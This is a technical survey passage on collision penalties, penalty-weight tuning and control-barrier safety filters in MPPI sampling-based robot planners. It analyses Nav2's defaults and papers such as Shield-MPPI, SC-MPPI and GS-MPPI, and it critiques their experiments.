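*Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* is the official guide to the MPPI planner in Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots. By default, the planner draws 1,000 rollouts of 2.8 seconds each and uses a temperature of λ = 0.3. It adds up the scores from several cost functions, which Nav2 calls critics. Users choose between two critics for obstacles. The Cost critic takes its penalties from a map in which cells near an obstacle have higher values, and the Obstacles critic converts those map values into distances.

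| Critic | What it charges for | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hitting an obstacle | 1,000,000 |
| Cost | Coming very close to one | 300 |
| Cost | Overall weight of the critic | 3.81 |
| Obstacles | Hitting an obstacle | 100,000 |
| Obstacles | Coming within 10 cm of one | 20 |
| Obstacles | Coming within 55 cm of one | 1.5 |
| Goal | Distance from the goal | 5 |
| Path follow | Lack of progress along the path | 5 |
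| Path align | Straying from the path | 10 |

Each weight multiplies a different quantity, so a weight on progress about three times the weight on distance from obstacles doesn't mean that progress matters three times as much. These differences in scale hardly matter for the collision penalties, because at λ = 0.3 even a penalty of 1,000 would effectively remove a colliding rollout, as long as another rollout hits nothing.

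The task conflicts mainly with the smaller penalties, which also apply to rollouts that pass near an obstacle without touching it. If these are too high, according to Nav2, the robot slows down sharply at the edge of the penalty zone, jitters in narrow corridors, or does not enter the zone at all. Suppose a corridor leaves 25 centimetres of clearance, the penalty zone is 55 centimetres wide, and the penalty is the repulsion weight times the difference in metres, 0.3. If driving through the corridor lowers the path cost by 5, the robot enters only if the repulsion weight is below about 17. Doubling the reduction in path cost doubles this threshold.

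Steve Macenski, who developed the planner for Nav2, tuned the defaults in a fixed order, first adjusting the obstacle penalties to suit the width of the zone where they apply. The guide then advises raising the path-follow weight if the robot won't enter that zone, and setting the path-align weight last. Nav2 tuned the defaults for small robots and suggests a lower repulsion weight for larger ones. To help users find an imbalance, the planner can publish the total cost that each critic adds to the batch.

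Nav2 already adjusts some settings to the situation using hand-written rules. Within half a metre of the goal, the planner drops its general preference for open space so the robot can park beside a wall. It ignores the path-align critic when obstacles cover more than 7 per cent of the path, so the robot can drive around them. Nav2 also checks the final averaged trajectory for collisions over the next two seconds, so its safety doesn't depend on the penalty alone.

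### Too low and too high

When ρ is too low, the lowest-cost plan breaks the rule, as it did in the hall. A high ρ does harm only when the optimiser or the world model is imperfect, because a safe plan has v = 0 and incurs no penalty however large ρ is.

Real planners face uncertainty, and the penalty weight determines how much risk they accept. Suppose a planner averages the cost over random disturbances, as Zang and colleagues' formulation does, and going through a gap between two obstacles would reduce the task cost by 5 units. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of touching an obstacle in the gap, a fixed penalty of ρ adds 0.01ρ to the expected cost, so the gap is worth taking only if ρ is below 500. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the chance of contact would have to be below 1 in 200,000, and a robot among moving people might never find a route that safe.

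A high weight can also waste samples, because MPPI then uses only the few safe ones, or the single least bad one if none is safe. The gap between a weight too low to prevent violations and one high enough to stop the robot can be narrow. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested weighted CEM on a blocked lane, the robot drove through the forbidden disk at a shared weight of 2 and usually stopped at a weight of 5.

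### Tuning before the robot runs

*PRISM* (Dan, Hurova and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for cost weights in a planner for two robot arms that lift and carry objects together. The planner averages samples as MPPI does and refits their spread as CEM does. Its cost has separate weights for collisions, coordination between the arms and task progress, among other terms.

They tuned these weights, including the one on collisions, by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to predict how well an untested set of weights will perform and to estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries the set with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, updates the model and repeats. Each trial was a complete simulated task with a random starting position and target. The trial's score was the sum of penalties for collisions and poor coordination and a large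 penalty for failing the task.

Tuning took 1,000 trials per task, or three to nine hours on one graphics card. Replacing hand-set weights with tuned ones raised the success rate from 75 to 100 per cent for carrying a ball, from 60 to 95 for handing over a cube, from 45 to 90 for moving a tray and from 45 to 80 for lifting a box. The planner's computing time per step stayed about the same.

These gains are large, but they don't show how much safer the arms became, because the success rate counts a run as a failure if the planner predicted a significant collision, the arms ran out of time or the object fell. Dan and colleagues also tried each set of weights on a single random episode and kept the set with the lowest score, so a mediocre set could be chosen because its episode had an easy start. In a separate test of batch sizes, box lifting levelled off at a success rate of 55 to 60 per cent.

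If an automatic tuner judged a controller by the cost function it was tuning, it could improve the score just by lowering the weights. In *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing*, Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani (2026) therefore score every candidate with a separate, fixed cost and count its collisions separately. They require the probability of a collision during a run to be at most 15 per cent, arguing that a penalty alone cannot establish a safety constraint.

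Kimiaei and colleagues also keep the collision penalty ρ fixed. The tuner can change only the weights on clearance, path following and smoothness, the temperature λ and the spread of the samples. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025), which tunes a controller that doesn't use sampling, likewise excludes the weights that enforce limits from tuning. In MPPI, however, fixing ρ doesn't fix the strength of the guardrail, which depends on ρ/λ. Kimiaei and colleagues let λ range from 0.05 to 5, so the tuner could shrink the exponent that down-weights colliding rollouts by a factor of 100 without changing ρ.

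The experiments compared three tuners on three simulated vehicles, with 432 runs for each tuning. Two of the tuners were evolution strategies, which repeatedly sample settings and shift toward the best ones, much as CEM does with action sequences. Each tuner produced 33 controllers, and each controller was then tested on 32 new runs. A controller passed if it failed at most one of these runs, which was enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability was within the limit.

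The best tuner, an evolution strategy with an added line search, had 26 failures in 1,056 runs, and 28 of its 33 controllers passed. The other two tuners had 49 failures each, and 19 and 21 of their controllers passed. A controller that didn't pass may still have been within the limit, because one with a true failure probability of 5 per cent would pass only about half the time. Even with no failures, the rule requires 19 runs to confirm a limit of 15 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Passing doesn't show how a controller would perform in conditions that the simulation leaves out.

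### Trying many weights at once

Tuning in advance gives one set of weights for every situation, although the weight that a constraint needs changes with the robot's state. Zang and colleagues' controller, SIT-LMPC, chooses the weight again at every control step. They designed it for robots that repeat a task, such as driving laps of a track. From its successful laps, the controller builds a safe set around the states it has visited and learns to estimate the remaining cost from each state. It has two linear penalties, each with its own weight. One charges a rollout for leaving the track, and the other charges it for ending outside the safe set. The method works as follows:

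1. Before the first lap, draw many pairs of weights at random, each weight uniformly between zero and a maximum.
2. At each control step, sample a batch of action sequences and roll each one out once.
3. For each pair of weights, score all the rollouts and compute MPPI's weighted average. This gives one candidate plan per pair.
4. Predict where each candidate plan leads, and check whether it satisfies both constraints.
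5. If any candidate is feasible, choose the cheapest feasible one. Otherwise, choose the one with the smallest total violation.
6. Execute the first action of the chosen plan, and return to step 2.

The comparison in step 5 is fair even though the candidates come from different weights, because both penalties are zero for a feasible plan. The method also adds little computing time, because all pairs of weights share the same rollouts, which require the most computation. The controller ran at more than 100 steps a second on a small car's onboard computer.

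In the earlier batch of 1,000 samples with λ = 1, 50 samples pass 60 centimetres to the left of the pillar's centre. The other 950 pass through the centre on average, and each has a cost 2 units lower before the penalty is added. Suppose the controller randomly draws penalties of 2, 5, 8 and 14 for the pillar. The averaged paths then pass about 3, 31, 57 and 60 centimetres from the centre. The pillar's radius is 50 centimetres, so only the last two are feasible. If shorter paths have a lower cost, the controller picks the one at 57 centimetres.

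Choosing the lowest-cost feasible plan tends to select a low weight and a thin margin. Drawing weights at random doesn't help when the safe samples split evenly around the pillar, because every weight then gives the same average path, which runs straight through the pillar. Step 4 detects this collision, but step 5 has no collision-free plan to choose.

Zang and colleagues compared SIT-LMPC with ABC-LMPC, an earlier method that uses CEM and a high constant penalty. On a simulated race car with noise in its sensors and controls, SIT-LMPC stayed on the track for all 150 laps, while ABC-LMPC frequently crashed partway through. They repeated each experiment five times. With a fixed high weight in place of the random draws, SIT-LMPC drove more slowly, and with a fixed low weight it became unsafe. These results don't rule out that a well-tuned constant between the two would have done as well as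 the random draws.

They also raced a one-fifth-scale car on grass. A slow controller drove the first safe lap in 52.13 seconds, following the centre of the track at 2 metres per second. Over later laps, SIT-LMPC raised the average speed by 75 per cent, to 3.5 metres per second, without an accident. Its lap time was 31.43 per cent faster than that of ABC-LMPC, which crashed repeatedly. The two methods differ in their planners and cost estimates as well as their penalties, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to the adaptive weight.

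### Counting the samples that break a rule

*DM-MPPI* adapts a single weight gradually. At each control step, the planner computes r, the fraction of its samples that break a constraint, and updates a running average r̂. It then raises ρ if the average is above a target r* and lowers ρ if it is below:

r̂ ← 0.9·r̂ + 0.1·r

ρ ← ρ + η·(r̂ − r*)

If many samples break the constraint, the penalty is probably too weak, so the planner raises the weight ρ. The step size η sets how fast ρ changes, and the planner keeps ρ between a minimum and a maximum.

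However, r counts every sample equally, even those that MPPI gives almost no weight. Suppose the plan passes 60 centimetres from the centre of the pillar, which is safe, and the samples spread around it with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. About 41 per cent of the samples hit the pillar. If the plan passes at 45 centimetres instead, the robot collides, but the fraction rises only to 51 per cent. With a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the fraction is 2 per cent for the safe plan and 84 per cent for the colliding one. The fraction is a good measure of the plan's safety only when the noise is small compared with the obstacle.

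With wide noise and a target of 10 per cent, the planner keeps raising ρ even though the plan is safe. To reach the target, the plan would have to pass about 114 centimetres from the centre, leaving 64 centimetres of clearance. Raising the weight may never move it that far, because the effect of ρ on the average levels off. The weight then climbs to its maximum for no benefit.

The fraction of violating samples affects the required penalty weight, but the planner could calculate this effect directly from the current batch. Raising the fraction from 50 to 95 per cent increases the required weight by only about 2.9λ, whereas the running update keeps adding to ρ for as long as the fraction stays above the target. To measure the plan's safety, a planner can roll out the averaged plan, as SIT-LMPC does.

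*DM-MPPI* tests its method on a simulated car on two tracks with obstacles, using eight random seeds. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the number of boundary violations.

| Planner | Heart-shaped track | Figure-eight track |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPPI, 200 samples | 6.0 ± 5.2 | 5.3 ± 4.1 |
| Ordinary MPPI, 500 samples | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| DM-MPPI, basic version | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.7 |
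| DM-MPPI, adaptive version | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

*DM-MPPI* concludes that the adaptive version has the fewest violations on both tracks, but ordinary MPPI with 500 samples did slightly better on the heart-shaped one. On each track, the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. The adaptive version also adjusts its temperature and noise, slows down before bends and adds a barrier cost at the boundary. No two planners in the comparison differ only in whether ρ adapts, so the results don't show whether the adaptive penalty helps.

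### Lagrange multiplier updates

The update in DM-MPPI resembles a much older one from constrained optimisation, which many methods for safe reinforcement learning use. It replaces the fraction of violating samples with a measured cost c, such as the number of collisions per run, and the target with a budget d:

ρ ← max(0, ρ + η·(c − d))

The penalty weight ρ grows in proportion to the accumulated excess while the cost is over budget, and shrinks while the cost is under budget. If ρ settles at a positive value, the cost equals the budget and ρ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, so the designer doesn't need to know the multiplier in advance.

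The process often oscillates before it settles. For example, suppose we minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, a problem whose multiplier is 2. The Lagrangian version adds ρ(x − 1) to the cost, a term that is negative when x is below the limit. At each step, x moves a fifth of the way to the minimum of this total cost, and ρ grows by the current excess, x − 1. Starting from x = 2 and ρ = 0, the weight reaches the correct value of 2 after two steps. But x is still at 1.9, so ρ keeps growing and reaches 4.3 by the time x falls below the limit at step 6. The excessive weight pushes x down to 0.4 at step 10. While x is below the limit, ρ shrinks to 0.6, which is too low, so x rises above the limit again and reaches 1.36 at step 20.

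A hinge penalty would avoid the drop below the limit, because it is exact for any ρ above 2. Planners usually use a hinge penalty, so overshooting ρ does less harm in them than in the Lagrangian version, apart from its effects on sampling.

The standard remedy for such oscillation in control engineering is a PID controller, which adds two corrections to the accumulated excess. The proportional correction depends on the current excess, so it acts at once and disappears as soon as the excess does. If the weight in the example is the accumulated excess plus four times the current excess, x reaches the limit in six steps and never falls below 0.97. The derivative correction depends on how fast the excess is changing, so it raises ρ while the cost is climbing toward the budget, before any violation. However, it is sensitive to noise, because the difference between two independent noisy measurements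 varies more than either measurement.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that both corrections need tuned gains. The designer then has to choose three numbers instead of ρ. Yu and colleagues also explain why the update can't just set the multiplier to its best value at each step. For a fixed policy, that value is zero whenever the cost is under budget and the maximum allowed whenever it is over. Using it would therefore switch the penalty fully on or off each time the cost crossed the budget. A quadratic term smooths the switch, but the penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the budget.

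Their own method can start the penalty earlier. It adds a second average cost to the mean cost, and this second average weights episodes with a high penalised reward exponentially more, much as MPPI weights low-cost rollouts. The penalty starts when the sum of the two averages exceeds the budget. With a budget of 50, a mean cost of 30 and a weighted cost of 25, the sum is 55, so the penalty is active although the mean cost is within the budget.

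Yu and colleagues tested the method on HASARD, a set of tasks in which agents act on first-person images. In 6 of 18 settings, it earned more reward than the human baseline while staying within the cost budget, and in four of those its cost was also lower than the baseline's. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new multiplier rule from that of the rest of the learning algorithm. Yu and colleagues also prove that the method finds the exact optimum only if its smoothing parameter matches a value that depends on the unknown optimal multiplier.

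### When the weight falls

A weight that can fall may be too low when the robot next needs it. On an open stretch of track, no sample breaks a rule, so DM-MPPI lowers ρ at every step until it reaches its minimum. Suppose an obstacle then appears, half the samples hit it, and the target is 10 per cent. The running average doesn't exceed the target until the third step, which is when ρ starts to rise. The simulated car plans every tenth of a second and can drive at 2.5 metres per second, so it may cover 75 centimetres in those three steps. SIT-LMPC avoids this delay because its choice of weight doesn't depend on its earlier weights.

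A designer can set the minimum of ρ high enough for the worst expected case, but the controller then has most of the drawbacks of a large constant weight. Setting the budget to zero and counting only violations stops ρ from falling, so every violation, including one caused by a sensor error, raises ρ permanently. With a positive budget, a Lagrange multiplier update can settle where violations continue at the permitted rate.

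These schemes also need violations to learn from. Offline tuners can get them from harmless simulated crashes. SIT-LMPC and DM-MPPI use predicted violations, so neither reacts to a collision that the world model fails to predict. The rally car's clockwise laps had this problem.

An update based on measured costs can respond to errors in the model, but only after the machine has broken the rule. The CAP method, which plans with a learned world model, corrects its penalty using the costs the agent actually incurs. Rare accidents provide little information for such an update. If a robot hits someone once in 1,000 runs, it has about a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 100 runs without a collision. If it does, an update that counts only collisions would lower ρ or leave it unchanged during those runs.

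## Barrier terms and safety filters inside MPPI

The penalties described so far add nothing to a rollout's cost until one of its predicted states breaks a rule. Several versions of MPPI act earlier, while the robot is still approaching the boundary. Some change only the cost, while others correct the actions enough to make a penalty unnecessary.

### Why a logarithmic barrier suits sampling badly

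The logarithmic barrier, −ρ·log h, also acts early. It works well in solvers that start from a safe plan and improve it in small steps, because the rising cost keeps them from reaching the boundary. An MPPI sample, however, can skip the last few centimetres, where the barrier is steepest. The robot in the hall can cover 20 centimetres per time step, so a sample can jump from 15 centimetres outside the pillar to 5 centimetres inside it. Its cost is then infinite and its weight zero, which has the same effect as discarding it.

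The barrier also penalises safe driving. MPPI's exponential turns the barrier cost of one step into a factor of h^(ρ/λ) in the sample's weight. With ρ = λ, five steps along a wall at a clearance of 10 centimetres multiply the weight by 0.00001, even if the robot never gets closer.

A control barrier function limits the speed of approach instead. In discrete time, the condition is

h(next) ≥ α·h(now),

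where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the clearance may shrink by at most a fifth per step. For the robot in the hall, whose steps last a tenth of a second, this allows an approach at 1 metre per second from 50 centimetres away and 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away. Beyond one metre, even its top speed satisfies the condition. Driving along a wall at a constant clearance always does.

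If the robot meets the condition at every step, its clearance after k steps is at least αᵏ times the original clearance, so it never becomes negative. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property control engineers call forward invariance. If a disturbance pushes the robot inside the boundary, h becomes negative, and the same condition makes the depth of the violation shrink by at least a fifth per step.

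This argument works only if some action meets the condition. Strictly, h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has such an action within the machine's limits. The clearance qualifies for the robot in the hall, which can stop at once, but not for a car, which can't brake in time if it is 10 centimetres from a wall and moving toward it at 2 metres per second. *BR-MPPI* (Parwana, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers often impose the condition with a plausible h even when they can't show that it can always be satisfied.

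### Shield-MPPI

Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, add the condition to MPPI's cost. Each step of a rollout costs an extra

C·max(0, α·h(now) − h(next)).

Suppose a fast robot is 2 metres from an obstacle and α = 0.8. Its next clearance should be at least 1.6 metres, so a move that leaves only 1.2 metres adds a penalty of 0.4C, even though the robot hasn't hit anything. The barrier term is a linear penalty, with weight C, for breaking a stricter rule than "do not collide". Like any other penalty, it reduces a violating sample's influence but doesn't remove the sample.

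The barrier term is stricter than an ordinary collision penalty, so a shorter planning horizon is enough. It penalizes a rollout from the first step that approaches an obstacle too fast, whereas a collision penalty has no effect on a rollout that ends just before the obstacle.

MPPI may still return a plan that breaks the condition, especially if it draws few samples, so Shield-MPPI repairs the plan before the car executes it. It sums the shortfalls, max(0, α·h(now) − h(next)), over the first part of the plan and uses gradient descent to change the actions so that the sum shrinks. This requires derivatives of the world model, which MPPI otherwise doesn't need. To keep the repair fast enough for real-time control, Yin and colleagues stop after a fixed number of gradient steps, even if the shortfall is not yet zero, and they describe the repair as a heuristic.

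Their safety guarantee therefore covers any action sequence that meets the condition, but the repair may not find one. For their car, h is the square of half the track's width minus the square of the car's distance from the centre line. This h does not depend on sideways speed, so a car sliding toward the edge may have no action that satisfies the condition.

Yin and colleagues compared five controllers on a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car with random disturbances. In the table, a crash means the car hit the edge of the track and stopped, and a collision means it scraped the edge and kept going.

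| Controller | Crash rate | Collisions per lap | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield-MPPI | 2% | 0.13 | 5.04 |
| Covariance-steering MPC | 8% | 0.14 | 4.72 |
| Risk-aware MPPI | 15% | 0.38 | 5.13 |
| MPPI with perfect tracking | 31% | 0.74 | 4.94 |
| MPPI | 46% | 1.02 | 4.90 |

All five used the same cost function, which Yin and colleagues deliberately designed badly to cause collisions. The cost function seems to have caused most of the crashes, since MPPI with perfect tracking, a hypothetical controller whose car always ends up exactly where the model predicted, still crashed about two-thirds as often as ordinary MPPI.

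Another test in the Shield-MPPI paper varied the weight on the car's distance from the centre line between 0 and 50. Shield-MPPI never crashed, while MPPI crashed more often as the target speed rose. The paper doesn't report varying the fixed penalty for leaving the track, which is MPPI's actual guardrail. The results therefore show that Shield-MPPI tolerates a badly tuned cost, but they don't show that it beats a well-tuned penalty.

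The savings in computation are clearer. On the real car, on a track with bumps that the model didn't include, Shield-MPPI planned 220 times a second on an ordinary processor with only 20 samples. It averaged 4.61 metres per second, compared with 2.60 for MPPI with 20 samples and 4.30 for MPPI with 10,000 samples on a graphics card. In simulations, the cost term alone reduced collisions, and adding the repair reduced them further, most of all with short horizons and few samples. With 50 samples and a horizon of about 1.5 seconds, Shield-MPPI had no collisions in 100 simulated runs.

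Other researchers have also tested safety filters on a deliberately poor MPPI controller. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes one with a heavy collision penalty, only 10 rollouts per plan and a cost left unoptimised to make violations more frequent. Without a filter, the controller broke the safety rule in every trial of one example and in 82 per cent of trials with a model race car. If 5 per cent of samples were safe, a batch of 10 would contain no safe sample 60 per cent of the time, so these failures are little evidence of how penalties perform with a batch of normal size.

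Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, extend the barrier penalty to rules with deadlines. Suppose a rover at position x = −2 must reach x ≥ 0 within five steps. Keeping the barrier x + 5 − t non-negative, where t counts the steps, requires only x ≥ −5 at the start but x ≥ 0 at step 5, so the rover meets the deadline. They prove that a controller satisfies the whole specification if it meets the exact barrier condition at every step. They say the theorem doesn't directly cover their algorithm, which uses a linear approximation of the condition. The algorithm also assumes that a suitable action always exists, which they call a standard assumption for barrier functions in MPPI.

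### Barrier values added to the state

Gandhi, Almubarak and Theodorou (2023), in *Safe Importance Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, use a barrier to steer the samples instead of scoring them. Their method, SC-MPPI, adds a barrier value β to the robot's state. If β = 1/h, for example, it is 1 at a clearance of one metre and 10 at ten centimetres. The method works as follows:

1. Use differential dynamic programming, a gradient-based planner, to turn the current plan into a safer one.
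2. From the same calculation, take a feedback gain K, which sets how strongly the actions respond to β.
3. In each rollout, apply the planned action plus random noise plus K·β.
4. Score the rollouts on the task and average them as usual.

As a sample nears an obstacle, β grows and the feedback steers the sample away, so the cost function doesn't need to penalize β. In the derivation, any sample that still leaves the safe set has infinite cost and therefore zero weight.

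The guarantee comes from a theorem that a trajectory starting in the safe set stays there if and only if β stays finite. However, the gradient-based planner calculates the feedback around a particular plan, and the feedback is valid only near that plan, while the noise can move a sample any distance from it. The gradient-based planner also needs a safe starting plan, which MPPI may not supply. Gandhi and colleagues suggest relaxed barriers, which stay finite outside the safe set, but then a finite β no longer proves that the trajectory is safe.

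They compared SC-MPPI with ordinary MPPI on a simulated drone flying among 19 obstacles. The MPPI baseline had a penalty proportional to β².

| Test | Controller | Crashed | Reached target | Safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, less noise | MPPI | 1.05% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| 3 seconds, less noise | SC-MPPI | 0.84% | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| 4 seconds, more noise | MPPI | 0.20% | 80.4% | 45% |
| 4 seconds, more noise | SC-MPPI | 3.50% | 95.2% | 58.4% |

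SC-MPPI reached the target more often than MPPI but wasn't safer. In the shorter test, SC-MPPI crashed 8 times in 950 flights and MPPI crashed 10 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the longer test, MPPI crashed less often. Gandhi and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.000001 in the shorter test and 0.0001 in the longer one, and don't report searching for a better value. In the longer test, they also weighted position error 100 times as heavily for SC-MPPI as for MPPI, which could explain both SC-MPPI's higher success rate and its extra crashes.

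The weights on position were equal in the shorter test, so the large gain there must have another cause. Better samples can't explain much of it, because the share of safe samples was almost the same for both methods. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that starting from a better plan mattered more.

Wang, Cheng and Tao (2025), in *MPPI-DBaS*, also add a barrier value to the state, but they penalize it in the cost function in place of the usual fixed collision penalty. Their planner also adapts its noise by multiplying the variance of the samples by μ·ln(e + B), where B is the barrier cost of the current plan and μ was 0.4 in the experiments. In open space, B is close to 0 and the factor is about 0.4. If B rises to 100 near an obstacle, the factor is about 1.85, so the samples spread about twice as widely and are more likely to find a way around.

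In simulation, a car had to follow a path through narrow gaps. MPPI-DBaS succeeded in all 20 runs, while MPPI with a fixed collision penalty succeeded in one, stopped in 11 and collided in 8. Wang, Cheng and Tao don't report the penalty's weight or any attempt to tune it. They blame some of the stops on samples that spread too narrowly to find a route, a problem that a different penalty weight wouldn't solve. Because MPPI-DBaS changed both the penalty and the noise, the comparison can't show how much the barrier contributed.

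Wang, Cheng and Tao say the barrier state ensures safety, relying on the same theorem as SC-MPPI. But their planner only adds β to a cost that MPPI averages over, and this does not guarantee that β stays finite on the path the car actually follows.

### Barrier rates as sampled variables

The factor α in Shield-MPPI is a constant that the designer has to choose. A value close to 1 makes the robot cautious everywhere, while a low value lets it rush toward obstacles. BR-MPPI lets the planner choose the rate of approach itself. It replaces the inequality with an equation for each obstacle,

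h(next) = (1 − a)·h(now),

and samples changes in the rate a along with the robot's actions. A rate of 0.2 means that the clearance shrinks by a fifth, and a rate of −0.1 means that it grows by a tenth. Random actions and random rates rarely satisfy the equation, so a projection step adjusts both until they do, to a linear approximation.

The guardrail is still a cost, but it applies to the rate, a. Within a buffer zone around each obstacle, every step adds a/h to the cost, where h is the clearance. At h = 0.1, approaching with a = 0.2 adds 2, and retreating with a = −0.2 subtracts 2. Outside the buffer, the planner can choose any rate without penalty. Parwana and colleagues say that samples can still pass through obstacles, and they leave for future work a proof that the method satisfies the constraints when actions are limited.

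With 1,000 samples each, BR-MPPI drove a simulated robot through narrow gaps, while ordinary MPPI took a detour. With 20,000 samples, MPPI found similar paths through the gaps. When the robot was a hexagon instead of a point, MPPI stayed near its starting position and BR-MPPI reached the goal. On a real quadrotor with a rectangular frame, MPPI couldn't enter a corridor that BR-MPPI flew through.

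Parwana and colleagues chose not to retune MPPI for each robot, to test whether the methods worked without it. The baseline's obstacle cost was also 1/h for the nearest obstacle, which penalizes a robot for being in a narrow passage even if it touches nothing. A hinge penalty wouldn't do this, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary guardrail penalty would have kept the robot out of the gaps.

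### Weights multiplied by a probability

*BC-MPPI* removes the penalty from the cost and changes the weights directly. A neural network estimates the probability P that a sample satisfies the constraints, and the planner multiplies the sample's MPPI weight by P. With several constraints, it multiplies the weight by the product of their probabilities.

This is still a penalty, because multiplying exp(−S/λ) by P has the same effect as adding λ·ln(1/P) to the cost. The discount conveniently doesn't depend on the temperature, but it can be weak. In the earlier batch of 1,000 samples with λ = 1, 950 samples violate the rule and each saves 2 units of task cost. If the network assigns each violator a 1 per cent probability of being safe and each of the other 50 samples a probability of 1, the violators still have 58 per cent of the total weight. To bring their share below 1 per cent, their predicted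 probability of being safe would have to be below about 0.00007.

The network in the experiments was far less accurate than that. It learned from 1,000 simulated rollouts and explained only 8 per cent of the variance in constraint violations on new data. Its 113 inputs were 13 numbers for the initial state and 100 for the planned controls. A drone's position, orientation and velocities normally fill all 13 state variables, so the network would have had no information about where the moving obstacles were.

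The penalty-only baseline, which never reached its target, added a fixed penalty of 1,000 for a violation. *BC-MPPI* reports no tuning of this number and doesn't give the temperature, so we don't know how strongly the penalty discounted trajectories that violated the guardrail. A weak discount alone wouldn't explain the result, because a drone that ignored its guardrail would fly toward the target and should sometimes get through a scene with only three obstacles. The baseline's complete failure suggests a problem elsewhere in its cost or settings, so the comparison is poor evidence that penalties can't work.

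A second baseline, which rejected unsafe samples, did much better. *BC-MPPI* had fewer collisions than this baseline in the most complex scenes and stayed a few centimetres closer to the target, but it planned more slowly. *BC-MPPI*'s claimed bound on the probability of a violation depends on the network's estimates being right.

### A filter inside every rollout

A safety filter changes the planner's proposed action as little as possible to meet the barrier condition, so it needs no penalty. Suppose the robot in the hall is 50 centimetres from the pillar, where the limit on its approach is 1 metre per second. If the planner proposes 1.8 metres per second toward the pillar and 0.6 sideways, the filter lowers the speed toward the pillar to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

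Filtering only the executed action can trap the robot. If the planner keeps steering straight at the pillar's centre, the filter slows the robot more and more as it approaches, but never turns it aside. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe such unwanted resting points and warn that filters can also cause endless cycles or trajectories that grow without limit. For linear systems, they tune the controller and filter together, and in simulation this removed stable resting points in front of obstacles.

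Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling*, address the problem by putting the filter inside the world model. In their method, GS-MPPI, each rollout predicts the result of the filtered action instead of the proposed one:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, filter(xₜ, uₜ)).

With the filter applied in the prediction, a sample that heads straight for the pillar stalls in front of it, ends far from the goal, and has a high task cost. A sample that turns early gets past. MPPI therefore favors the detour based on the task cost alone, and the cost in the simulations has no obstacle term. The planner also wastes no samples on collisions. Before the robot moves, the same filter corrects the chosen action again, at shorter time steps than the planner uses.

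Rabiee and Hoagg criticise Shield-MPPI for still spending samples on unsafe rollouts and for allowing small violations that improve the task cost. They also say that its penalty is hard to tune when there are several constraints. However, they don't test their own method, GS-MPPI, against either Shield-MPPI or MPPI with a penalty. Their simulated ground robot reached each of four goals without violating any of its nine constraints, which covered six obstacles, a surrounding wall and two speed limits.

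For this robot, GS-MPPI's filter uses ḣ + c·h as its barrier, where h is the clearance, ḣ is its rate of change and c is a positive constant. The filter can't use the clearance alone because the robot controls its acceleration, which immediately affects ḣ but not the robot's position. Keeping the barrier non-negative ensures that the clearance doesn't shrink faster than c·h.

The theorem behind GS-MPPI states that a robot starting in the certified safe set never leaves it. It assumes continuous time, an exact model, and that the robot's actions can change the barrier value wherever it would otherwise drift across the boundary. The proof puts no limit on the size of the correction, so it doesn't cover a robot whose motors are too weak to carry it out.

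### How smoothing can close a gap

GS-MPPI combines all its barriers into one so that a simple formula can calculate the filtered action. The obvious combination is the smallest barrier value, but this has a kink wherever two barriers are equal. Rabiee and Hoagg therefore use a smooth approximation,

h_soft = −(1/s)·ln(e^(−s·h₁) + e^(−s·h₂) + …),

where s is the sharpness. This value is always below the true minimum, so the approximation errs on the side of caution.

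In Exact-Safe MPPI, published in October 2026, Coker and Cui show that this caution can make a passable gap impassable. Halfway between two equal obstacles, h₁ and h₂ have the same value h, and the formula gives h − ln 2/s. In one of their examples, the true barrier value at the best point in the gap is 0.40. With s = 1.5, the smoothing subtracts ln 2/1.5 = 0.46, which leaves −0.06. The filter then forbids the whole passage, although each individual constraint allows it. More samples don't help, because the filter keeps them all out of the gap.

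A sharpness s above about 1.75 would open this gap. The loss from smoothing grows as ln k/s, where k is the number of equal barriers, and almost disappears where one barrier is clearly the smallest. Smoothing therefore does the most harm in tight spaces, where several obstacles are equally close.

Exact-Safe MPPI keeps the true minimum. At the kink, a filter that considers only the nearest obstacle could push the robot into the other one. The method therefore selects every barrier within a small tolerance δ of the minimum and looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies all of their conditions. The planner solves this quadratic program at every step of every rollout and again for the executed action. The program can relax a condition while the robot is away from the boundary, but the amount of relaxation allowed shrinks to zero at the boundary.

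Coker and Cui prove that the certified set is forward invariant if the quadratic program has a solution everywhere near that set and the program's solutions stay bounded. When a barrier value reaches zero in the certified set, it is the minimum, so the filter includes it and, by continuity, also included it just before. No relaxation remains at zero, so the barrier value can't decrease further.

The theorem's main assumption is that one action can satisfy all nearby constraints at once. The theorem also applies only to continuous time, while the rollouts use discrete steps. Large steps can carry a trajectory out of the certified set, though Coker and Cui saw no executed trajectory leave it with steps of 0.002 seconds.

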